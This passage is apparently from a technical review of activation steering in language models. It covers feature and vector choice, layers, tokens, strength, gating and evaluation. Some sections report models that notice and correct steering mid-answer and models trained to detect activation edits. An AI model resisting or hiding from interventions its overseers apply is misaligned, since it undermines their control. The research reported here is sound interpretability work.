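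Templeton and colleagues also compared features with difference-of-means vectors built from one or two examples. The vectors steered about as well as the features in two of seven cases. Only the features worked in the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. But they had picked the seven cases because feature steering worked in them, and they note that vectors built from more examples might do as well as features or better.

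Anthropic then put Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model steered with the bridge feature, online for 24 hours. It would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic said it had neither told the model to play a part nor trained it further. The demo clearly showed that a feature can dominate what a model talks about, but it didn't include measurements of how often this worked or how much the answers got worse.

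### Repeating it with the Eiffel Tower

A later replication made some of those measurements on the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the Eiffel Tower as the concept. Public SAEs covered seven of the model's 32 layers, and the replication used the only clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15. The feature's largest value on the training data was 4.77. The Claude recipe of 5 to 10 times the maximum would have meant a strength of roughly 25 to 50, but the model almost always wrote gibberish at strengths above 20.

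The usable range was narrow and varied with the prompt. When the experimenters asked the model who it was, adding 8 units made it claim to be a large metal structure, and adding 11 made it repeat itself senselessly. When they asked for business ideas, adding 8 had no obvious effect, and adding 11 made it clearly mention the tower.

To find the best strength, they used AxBench to grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 on mention of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at that layer, or about twice the feature's usual maximum. They then tested the steered model at this strength on 400 prompts and compared it with an unsteered model whose system prompt told it to mention the tower in every answer. The steered model averaged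 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its combined score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the prompted model.

These averages hide how often steering failed outright. An average of 0.44 means that at least 56 per cent of the steered answers got a zero on one or more of the three grades, because an answer with no zeros has a harmonic mean of at least 1.

Switching from adding to clamping, at the strength already tuned for adding, made the model mention the tower more without harming the other two grades. The experimenters suggest that clamping may keep the feature from rising too high once the model has begun writing about the tower, or may counteract other features that suppress the concept. The first explanation fits the identity above better. At twice the maximum, the current value meaningfully affects the size of the push. An ordinary SAE value is also never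 negative, so clamping cannot push harder than adding the same number, and is unlikely to overcome a suppressing feature that adding could not.

A lower temperature, which makes word choice less random, and a mild repetition penalty improved fluency further. Steering more features did not help much. The experimenters found 19 Eiffel Tower features and used an automatic search to set strengths for two of them, then for eight, in layers 11 to 23. Fluency and relevance rose a little, mentions of the tower fell slightly, and the combined score was only marginally better than with one feature. The features may have been redundant, or the search, which relied on noisy grades, may have missed the best combination.

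The result for clamping conflicts with an earlier one. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested adding and clamping on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts at each of four layers, and found adding better every time. The combined scores, out of 2, were as follows.

| Operation | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
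| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.088 |

A variant that raises low values to the target but leaves higher ones alone averaged 0.090, so excessive lowering was not the problem.

The two studies differ in model, SAE and concepts, and any of these could explain the conflict. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also found, oddly, that clamping to small values affected the model much as clamping to large ones did. Their printed formula takes a feature's current value from the encoder's inner product without replacing negative numbers with zero. If their code did the same, clamping a feature from −20 to 1 would push it by 21, so a low setting would act like a high one. This is a guess, but it would explain both this result and the poor scores.

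The Gemma result covers far more concepts than the Eiffel Tower result, which comes from one carefully chosen feature. Adding is the simpler default, but a clamp is worth trying when the text deteriorates after the model starts writing about the topic.

### Choosing the layer

Templeton and colleagues steered in the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there, and many others have done the same. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of layer matters. They added difference-of-means vectors to five models to make them favour answers that fit a personality trait. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards conscientiousness, intervening in the early layers did almost nothing, layer 15 helped, and some other layers made the model less conscientious than it was without steering.

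Trying every layer takes a lot of computation, especially for combinations of layers, so several methods instead predict good layers from the contrasting texts. LayerNavigator favors layers where the two groups of activations are easy to separate and where the differences within pairs point in similar directions. TopoSteer puts all the coordinates on a common scale, takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, and treats each difference as a point. It joins the points with the shortest possible network of straight links. The layer's score is the total length of the links, and TopoSteer favors the layer with the highest score. For three points at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2), the links have lengths 1 and 2, so the score is 3. A high score means that the differences vary a lot from pair to pair.

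The percentages below are the average probability that each model gave to the intended answer over six traits, when steered at one layer.

| Model | No steering | Random layer | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |

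Layer choice made a difference of several points in some models and almost none in Qwen 7B. The last column shows a variant that first scales every difference to the same length. Across all five models and one to three layers, it beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons and tied in one, while the original version won seven and lost seven. This result fits poorly with the theory, because Nguyen and colleagues argue that other methods go wrong by ignoring the lengths of the differences, and the variant also discards most of that information.

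The best layer for applying a direction may not be the layer it came from. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) took features from an SAE trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and got better results by applying them at layer 33, possibly because an earlier edit leaves the model more layers to incorporate it. However, the study was about models that notice and correct steering, and the researchers chose the layer where this was easiest to observe. A different layer might suit an engineer who wants the strongest effect.

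The SAE features that most directly promote particular words are in later layers, so a sensible search for features related to a broad topic would start around the middle layers and include some later ones.

### Choosing the tokens

An engineer can apply the edit to the prompt, the generated text or both. Editing both is common. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), for example, adds the same multiple of a decoder direction at every position, including the chat's formatting tokens. This makes the edit stronger at some positions than at others. In the paper's Qwen model, activations had an average length of 1,577 on the prompt and about 840 on the generated text, so the edit was almost twice as large relative to the activations on the generated text.

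*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared four choices of position for difference-of-means vectors. For each, the researchers looked for the smallest multiplier at which most answers began to break down.

| Steered tokens | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

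Both models tolerated far stronger steering when most of the prompt was left unedited. Perhaps heavy editing of the prompt disrupts how the model processes the request. However, the answers were at most 32 tokens long, so damage that builds up over longer text would not have appeared.

Steering every output token also seems unnecessary for many purposes. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with a fixed probability, using directions built from SAE features. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity from steering them all. Making the text more fearful or sad required steering about 70 per cent of the tokens to get over 75 per cent of the effect. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) and repetition both rose as the share of steered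 tokens grew. The best steering strength per token was higher when a smaller share of tokens was steered.

Steering a whole block of early tokens in a random half of the texts had roughly half the effect on fear. The other half of the texts received no steering, so this result doesn't show that early tokens matter less.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested early tokens more directly by steering only one to five tokens, beginning with the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less harm to accuracy on knowledge and mathematics questions. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it then refused the request without further steering. The effect could also last through a long passage of reasoning and change the format of the final answer.

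There are two routes by which a brief edit can persist. Later tokens can read the edited activation through attention, and they also follow the words that the edit caused the model to write. The experiments don't separate the two. For the first, Zhu and Zhu worked out roughly how strong a single edit must be to replace several weaker ones. If the edits have strength $\lambda$ at a set *S* of tokens, and a later token pays attention $a_i$ to token *i*, then one edit at token *j* needs the strength

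$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

If an attention head attends equally to four tokens, an edit to one of them must be four times as strong to approximately match the effect of editing all four on the head's output. The model's behaviour may still differ.

A refusal or a polite tone tends to continue once it has begun, but a recurring topic may not. None of these studies tested whether steering a single token would keep a model mentioning a bridge ten paragraphs later. Continuous steering is therefore safer for a topic, perhaps at a random half of the tokens if steering all of them makes the writing worse.

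### Steering at several layers

The residual stream carries an edit forward, so additions at several layers accumulate. Adding 5 units at each of three layers adds 15 in total, unless the layers in between cancel some of it. Clamping the feature to 5 at the same three layers resets its value to 5 each time. An engineer who switches from adding at one layer to adding at several should therefore reduce the multiplier.

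Even then, the benefit isn't guaranteed. *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that steering at all layers helped some models and not others. When Nguyen and colleagues chose layers of Qwen 3B only by how well they separated the two groups, adding layers lowered the score from 61.1 per cent with one layer to 56.4 with three, against 64.3 without steering. With the best selection method, the score rose from 71.8 to 79.7. Recomputing the vectors after each added edit to account for its effect slightly lowered the score in nine of ten cases with that method. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layers, and how many, separately for each input. It also notes that the layers that work best individually may not work best together.

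Directions that represent one concept at different layers can also point different ways and partly cancel. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by choosing SAE features that are linked across layers. They take SAEs at four layers of Gemma 2 2B and five of Llama 3.1 8B, and link a feature in one SAE to a feature in the next if both fire on the same text and their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10. This is a weak requirement, since identical directions have a similarity of 1. A link's score is the share of target texts in which it appears minus the share of contrasting texts, so a link that appears in 40 per cent of toxic texts and 10 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.3. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring links, averages the decoder directions of the linked features at each layer, and adds the same multiple of each average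 during generation.

CircuitSteer was tested on reducing toxicity (on two datasets), anger and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user). It was the most reliable of the nine methods compared, and the only one to achieve a reduction of at least 0.02 in all eight combinations of model and dataset while keeping perplexity within a set range. However, it had the largest reduction in only three of the eight. An older method that edits individual attention heads did better in four, including sycophancy in Llama, where its reduction was 0.356, compared with 0.156 for CircuitSteer.

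Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that trained SAE features, aligned directions and multiple layers are all necessary, but their test, in which they removed one component at a time, supports this less clearly. The numbers are reductions in the unwanted behaviour, and a dash means perplexity fell outside the range.

| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
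|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No alignment required | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Opposed directions only | – | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random features | – | 0.062 | – | – |
| One layer | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

Random features and opposed directions were worse throughout, so it matters what the engineer adds. But in Llama, steering a single layer tied with the full method on toxicity and clearly beat it on sycophancy, where it left perplexity almost unchanged while the full method raised it by 49 per cent. Only sycophancy in Gemma required every part of the method. The tie on toxicity is less impressive than it seems, because perplexity there fell to about an eighth of normal, which often indicates repetitive text. The permitted range for perplexity went down to a hundredth of normal.

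A separate control did suggest that the choice of features mattered more than the number of layers. When the researchers added ordinary difference-of-means vectors at CircuitSteer's layers, the behaviour did not improve and perplexity quickly left the range. All these tests involved reducing a behaviour. The closest evidence on making a model bring up a topic is the Eiffel Tower replication, where steering eight features over four layers was barely better than steering one.

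## Setting the strength

After choosing a direction, a layer and an operation, an engineer still has to choose a number for the strength. The range of strengths that work is usually narrow, and it depends on the concept, the prompt and the model.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* maps this range. The researchers steered three small open models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at 18 or 45 strengths depending on how they built the vector. A language model then labelled each of the 1.4 million answers as under-steered (no sign of the concept), successful, or over-steered (no longer coherent). As the strength rose, under-steering steadily fell and over-steering steadily increased, so the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all the strengths tested, the success rate was between 11 and 23 per cent, depending on the model and method. That average depends on which strengths the researchers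 included, but the variation between concepts doesn't. Some concepts went from no effect to broken text within a small range of strengths, while others could be steered successfully over a wide range. The prompt also mattered, but less than the concept.

### From strength to probability

The last step of the model explains much of this. The model scores each token *y* by the inner product of the final vector *r* with the stored vector $u_y$. If an engineer adds $\alpha v$ to the final vector, the score becomes

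$$(r + \alpha v)\cdot u_y = r \cdot u_y + \alpha\,(v \cdot u_y).$$

The score therefore shifts by $s = \alpha\,(v \cdot u_y)$, and doubling the strength doubles the shift. But softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose the edit raises the score of one topic word and leaves all the others alone. Its term in the softmax grows by a factor of $e^s$, the other terms stay the same, and the odds of the word grow by that factor too:

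$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{s}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If "bridge" starts with a probability of 1 per cent, its odds are 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. A shift of 3 multiplies them by about 20, which gives odds of 0.203 and a probability of 0.203/1.203, or about 17 per cent. A shift of 6 multiplies them by about 403, which gives odds of 4.08 and a probability of about 80 per cent.

| Shift in score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
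|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (%) | 1 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 17 | 36 | 60 | 80 |

The same arithmetic applies to all bridge-related words together, if the edit raises their scores equally. At a shift of 1, a reader of a short answer might not notice anything. At a shift of 6, four tokens in five would be about bridges, leaving too few others to form grammatical sentences. The useful strengths lie between these two, and the largest is perhaps three or four times the smallest.

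The right strength also depends on how probable the word was before steering. A logit shift of 6 raises a word with a probability of 0.01 per cent to only about 4 per cent. This fits the Eiffel Tower replication, where the same strength worked on one prompt and had no obvious effect on another.

The derivation leaves out several things. An edit usually changes the scores of many tokens, and only the differences between those scores affect the token probabilities. The model also rescales the final vector to a roughly constant length before scoring, so a large edit shrinks everything else in the vector. If *r* has length 10 and *v* is perpendicular to it, adding 10 units of *v* reduces the contribution of the original content to 71 per cent of its previous value, and adding 30 units reduces it to 32 per cent. The topic word's score levels off while the contribution of the context keeps shrinking,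 which is probably part of why extreme strengths make a model repeat one token forever.

Most steering is also applied many layers before the output. Later layers can amplify the edit, cancel it or turn it into something else, and each layer rescales its input. Finally, the formula describes a single token, but once the model has written "bridge", the word's presence in the text makes further mentions of bridges more likely even without steering.

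### Measuring strength against the activation

A strength of 10 means little unless one knows how long the activations are. Besides the Qwen average of 1,577 mentioned earlier, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports averages of 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, at the steered layers. Adding 10 units is therefore an edit of 29 per cent in Llama and 0.6 per cent in Qwen. A better measure is the relative strength,

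$$\rho = \frac{\alpha}{\|h\|},$$

where *v* has length one. If *v* is perpendicular to the activation *h*, the edit multiplies the activation's length by $\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ and turns it through an angle whose tangent is $\rho$. A relative strength of 0.5, about the best value in the Eiffel Tower replication, lengthens the activation by 12 per cent and turns it by 27 degrees. At 1 the figures are 41 per cent and 45 degrees, and at 2 the activation is more than twice as long and has turned by 63 degrees.

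Computing the relative strength separately for each token is safer than using an average activation length, which can mislead. The formula predicts that adding 1,000 units to a Qwen activation of average length (1,577) will lengthen it by 18 per cent, but the average increase in the study was 57 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the shorter activations on generated text, for which the formula predicts 55 per cent.

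The length of the steering vector also matters. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, vectors taken from a trained classifier needed multipliers about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors did in two of the models. The vectors varied in length, which may explain some of this gap.

Relative strength is a sensible starting point, but later layers respond more to some directions than to others. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* therefore calibrates each SAE feature by its effect. For an unrelated feature, the researchers looked for the strength at which a judge scored the model's first attempt at an answer 30 out of 100 on average. When they used one strength for all features, some features hardly affected the text and others turned it into gibberish.

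### When more strength changes the effect

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (May 2026) tested the assumption made so far, that more strength produces more of the same concept until the text becomes incoherent. Researchers commonly check an SAE feature's label by steering at one typical strength. The study instead tried a range of positive and negative strengths for each of three kinds of edit: a single feature, several nearly perpendicular features together, and random directions that distort the activation by the same amount. Most of the experiments used Qwen3 1.7B, with repeats on Gemma 2 2B and some on Llama 3.1 8B.

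One Qwen feature activates on disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI without feelings. The researchers asked the model questions such as whether it was sentient, and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. Amplifying the feature removed the disclaimers, which suggests that it does not simply represent them.

| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
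| Answers with a disclaimer (%) | 3.1 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 34.4 | 0 |
| Answers that a standard check flagged as broken (%) | 10.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |

At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a philosopher and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of the 96 answers avoided repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. In Qwen, the change of voice and the breakdown of the text mostly occurred together.

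Gemma provides the cleaner case. Adding −200 times a similar feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share speaking as "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent. The text remained almost as varied as normal. Suppressing a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, but the label gives no reason to expect the switch to "we". This result comes from 36 answers to three prompts at each strength.

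A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent change of this kind. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's text having already degraded at the strengths where its voice changed, so the search can't show that such changes are rare. They also found a feature whose topic words became less common at high strength because 88.9 per cent of the outputs were word loops or jumbled tokens.

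#### Suppressing three features at once

The researchers next tested three Qwen features, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When they added −500 times any one of them, Qwen still wrote an intact recipe for tomato soup, but when they added −500 times all three, it kept the layout of a recipe and filled it with codes, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

The joint edit is larger because its three directions add up to a vector of length 1.91, which makes an edit of 955 units. It should therefore be compared with single edits of about 1,000 units. At that size, the placeholder codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers with joint suppression, 1 of 90 with only the philosophy feature suppressed, and 6 of 2,400 with edits along random directions.

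This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the detector searched for the particular codes that joint suppression had produced. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, produced no such codes in 360 answers, but more of their answers were broken in other ways (8.3 to 54.2 per cent, compared with 4.2). The test on Gemma is better because the researchers could use a general check for broken text. Amplifying three features together broke 58.3 per cent of answers to unrelated tasks, whereas random edits of the same size broke 1.7 per cent. The damage therefore depends on the edit's direction as well as its size. An engineer who suppresses several features for one topic has to test them together, even if each is harmless alone.

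Matching the size of the edits also matters when amplifying features. At a multiplier of 500, the three Qwen features together put philosophical words into 88.9 per cent of recipes and car-repair instructions, while the philosophy feature alone put them into none. At a multiplier of 1,000, which makes its edit about as large as that of the three features at 500, the single feature put them into 55.6 per cent.

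#### Damage that the usual checks miss

The standard check flags an answer if it is nearly empty, repeats a word six times in a row or contains a long run of one character. An answer such as "I ponder the nature of thought. I ponder the nature of the self. I ponder the nature of thought" would pass. In some of the study's settings, the check flagged no answers even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal.

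The researchers therefore added the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and compared it with the ratio for unsteered answers to the same prompts. They also looked for repeated runs of five words. Measuring how likely the unsteered model finds the steered text would penalise successful steering too, since a real change of style also makes text less likely. Some steering still does well on the stricter measures. Amplifying one feature in Llama put the feature's vocabulary into 50 to 80 per cent of answers to unrelated tasks, and 83.3 per cent of those answers kept varied vocabulary and repeated no five-word run.

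Searches for a good strength that rely on the standard check will tend to settle on values that are too high.

### One vector for four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt deliberately produced a more extreme case. He used gradient descent to train a vector $v_1$ and four strengths $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_4$, so that adding $\alpha_i v_1$ steers a language model towards task *i* and not the other three. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

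These experiments contradict two ideas that researchers often attach to the linear representation hypothesis: that a longer vector along a feature's direction means more of the feature, and that adding two vectors combines their features. Nothing in a transformer guarantees either. Let *x* be the activation's value along some direction. Three neurons in a later layer could together compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-4),$$

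which is 1 at *x* = 3 and zero at 2 or below and at 4 or above. A later layer could thus switch on a behaviour for one band of strengths only, and other neurons could respond to other bands. This toy example shows only that such behaviour is possible, and the trained vectors may work differently.

The obvious defence is that Hewitt searched for strange vectors. An activation space with thousands of dimensions can contain many of them, and their existence doesn't show that the model uses them when it reads ordinary text. Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call SAE directions or differences of means more natural than his vectors, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better with less damage. He invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples.

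Steering well is poor evidence that a vector is natural, since it might work by exploiting a quirk of the later layers. Someone defending the claim that a direction stands for one concept could call an edit natural if it produces activations like those the model computes on ordinary text. But Templeton and colleagues generally had to set features to values beyond any in the training data to get interesting effects, so their most famous edits would be unnatural too. The defender could still claim that a direction stands for one concept within its ordinary range, but would have no assurance that it still does at the strengths engineers use.

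Other work weakens the case for treating the usual vectors as safe. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla built steering vectors for 950 concepts with four methods and broke them down into SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, which is no better than chance. This may be partly because the SAE's features can be missing or badly labelled.

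*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) keeps a central axis for each concept but proposes that the effect of steering also depends on the plane perpendicular to that axis. In this account, steering works easily in some sectors of the plane but not in others, which would explain why the same vector succeeds on one prompt and fails on the next.

Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts, which is all that the weak version of the hypothesis claims. He advises evaluating interventions thoroughly instead of assuming linearity. For steering towards a topic, this means that a feature's label is reliable only over the strengths someone has tested.

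### Varying the strength within an answer

A constant strength has to suit every token, including those where the topic is already present and those where it would make no sense. Several methods change the strength as the model writes.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, starts with a strong edit and lets it fade. At generated token *t*, counting from zero, the strength is

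$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k},$$

where $\omega$ and *k* control how fast it falls. With $\alpha$ = 600, $\omega$ = 1 and *k* = 3, the strengths are 600, 75, 22, 9 and so on, reaching about 1 at the eighth token. Xie also scales each edited activation back to its original length. The aim was to start Gemma 2 models on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and then leave them alone. Constant steering with SAE features tended to produce output like "Since Since Since", while the fading version beat difference-of-means vectors on mathematics benchmarks.

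For formatting instructions such as writing in lower case, Xie kept the strength constant. A recurring topic probably needs some continued steering too.

#### Steering only where the context calls for it

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, multiply the edit by a gate between 0 and 1. When the edit is an addition, their method becomes

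$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot h + b)}}.$$

The gate is a classifier trained on two sets of texts, one that needs steering and one that should stay as it is. Its output scales the edit, so a value of 0.9 applies nearly the full edit and 0.1 almost none. In one example from image generation, ordinary steering puts a pear into every picture, while the gated version does so only when the prompt is about fruit. An engineer could train a gate so that steering makes a language model mention bridges in answers about travel but not in recipes.

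The main test on language models was reducing toxicity. Adding the gate to existing steering methods improved the trade-off between toxicity and general performance, and the combination also beat three earlier conditional methods. The gate adds very little computation. It may be less accurate for single tokens than for whole texts, because individual tokens weren't labelled and each training example was therefore the average activation over a text.

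The strength can also depend on the activation without a gate. According to ZhiW, GPT-6 Astra's edit of the small Qwen model's weights amounts to pushing along a fixed direction *v* with a strength that varies linearly with the current activation *h*: $h' = h + (q \cdot h)\,v$, where *q* is called the "sensing vector". Ablating is the special case $q = -v$. Training the sensing vector improved on Astra's version.

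#### Choosing which tokens to steer

In the coin-flip experiments by Eshraghi and colleagues, steering a random half of the tokens kept nearly all of the reduction in toxicity. The odds formula alone cannot explain this result. If steering raises a word's probability from 1 to 17 per cent at half of the tokens and leaves it at 1 per cent elsewhere, the average is 9 per cent, so half of the gain is lost. Either the edits carry over to later tokens, or steering every token was stronger than necessary. Random steering also beat a carefully written prompt in five of six combinations of model and task.

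It is better still to choose the tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, compared ways of spending a fixed budget of steered tokens, with the same direction and strength throughout. Their simpler gate reads the activation's value along the steering direction and steers the tokens that are furthest from the target. The other gate also takes account of recent tokens. It computes the current shortfall $e_t$ from a target level and a running average of shortfalls $\bar{e}_t$, and steers with probability

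$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose that $p_0$ is 0.3 and both $\kappa$ values are 0.2. A shortfall of 1 at one token, with an average of 0.1, gives a probability of 0.52. If the text has been off target for a while and the average is 1 as well, the probability is 0.7.

With small budgets, both gates produced two to three times the effect of random steering. With moderate budgets, the gate with memory produced 89 to 92 per cent of the effect of full steering on fear and sadness. The researchers also checked for damage by steering Gemma 2 2B against toxicity while it answered ordinary requests. Two language models judged whether each steered answer was better than the unsteered one.

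| Tokens steered | Preferred by GPT-5 mini (%) | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.0 |
| All | 43.2 | 44.9 | 41.2 |
| Random half | 50.1 | 52.3 | 30.2 |
| Half, furthest from target | 57.1 | 56.4 | 24.5 |
| Half, gate with memory | 56.2 | 55.6 | 23.9 |

Perplexity stays close to normal with either informed gate. The preference scores above 50 are odd, because there is no obvious reason for an edit against toxicity to improve ordinary answers. They may be partly due to the repetition penalty and other corrections that the researchers combined with steering. The comparison between gates is more trustworthy, since every gate had the same corrections.

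When the model is steered toward the topic of bridges, a gate that steers the tokens furthest from that topic would push hardest where the text has least to do with bridges. This could help the text return to bridges after a digression, but it could also force them into passages where they don't belong. None of these experiments tested steering toward a topic.

### Predicting whether steering will work

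Some failures can be predicted before any steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering works better when the activation differences in the training pairs point in similar directions. Pairing the invented bridge passages used earlier with the passages about other things gives the differences (3, −1, 2), (5, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 0). The cosine similarities between them are 0.73, 0.76 and 0.39, which average 0.63. If the average were near zero, the mean difference would represent none of the pairs well, and a higher strength would be unlikely to help. The paper also found that steering worked better on datasets where the two groups of activations were further apart.

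This check covers a whole dataset, whereas the right strength varies from prompt to prompt. The researchers behind *When is Your LLM Steerable?* trained a predictor, SteerBoost, for individual attempts. It works as follows:

1. Generate the first six tokens with steering.
2. Run the same tokens through the model without steering.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers, for example by measuring how far the change points along the steering vector.
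4. Give these measurements to a set of decision trees, which predict whether the full answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

On concepts absent from training, the predictor's F1 score for difference-of-means vectors, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.72, where 1 is perfect. It correctly classified 87 to 93 per cent of over-steered answers but misclassified 20 to 37 per cent of successful ones as under-steered. By the trees' measure of importance, more than three quarters of the useful information came from the first two tokens.

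The main benefit is that the search uses fewer tokens. An engineer can have the predictor rank the candidate strengths, then generate full answers in that order until one succeeds. With up to 20 attempts, this found a working strength about 98 per cent as often as trying all 45, using about 11 per cent of the tokens. Starting from the weakest strength and stopping at the first success needs no trained predictor, but it used about two and a half times as many tokens as SteerBoost. For a single topic, this simpler search may be good enough.

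### Models that correct themselves

A model can also abandon the steered topic halfway through an answer. In one case from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation of probability. The steering was still on during this second attempt, which contained a stray reference to optics.

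The researchers asked five models for explanations, using 38 prompts, while steering them with features unrelated to the prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama restarted in 7.4 per cent of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved in under 1 per cent. None of 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. These figures count only explicit corrections, so they exclude answers in which a model returned to the subject without comment. Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated level, where the text was clearly off topic but still coherent.

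Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart an answer, so a restart doesn't show that the model senses the edit. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted more often than the steered model did (7 to 13.5 per cent, against 2 to 3 per cent in the matched comparison). About 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's.

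It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering on, answers scored 8.7 for relevance when the model wrote them from the beginning, 30.4 when it continued from a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 in the text after its own corrections. The researchers infer that a relevant context accounts for only about half of the recovery. Selection may explain some of the remaining gap, if the researchers took the corrections from answers that had already improved.

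Setting 26 SAE features to zero reduced restarts by a quarter, while doing the same to random features did not reduce successful corrections. Prompting had a much larger effect. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. An engineer who steers towards a topic should therefore check that the system prompt doesn't also tell the model to stick to the question.

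A model that notices an edit does not necessarily resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5 per cent of the edits with no false alarms and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases, yet the fine-tuned models were easier to steer than the originals. It is less clear whether models notice such edits without this training. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated existing experiments on many models and found that other factors could explain much of the apparent introspection.

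## Measuring the shift in topic, the damage, and the alternatives

If a steered model starts writing about bridges, an engineer still has to find out how often it does so, whether the bridge direction is responsible, and what else the edit changed. Adding one sentence to the prompt might also have worked better than steering.

### A test procedure

A reasonable test for a topic goes as follows.

1. Collect a few hundred prompts that have nothing to do with bridges, such as requests for recipes, and split them in two. Choose the steering strength on one half, and use only the other half from then on.
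2. Count how many answers mention bridges without steering.
3. Count again with steering, on the same prompts.
4. Repeat step 3 with several random directions, scaled so that each edit is as large as the bridge edit.
5. Grade the answers for fluency and for relevance to the request, and compare their variety of words with that of unsteered answers.
6. Test general ability, for example with exam questions and mathematics problems, with and without steering.
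7. Do the same for behaviours that nobody meant to change, such as refusing harmful requests or relying on social stereotypes.

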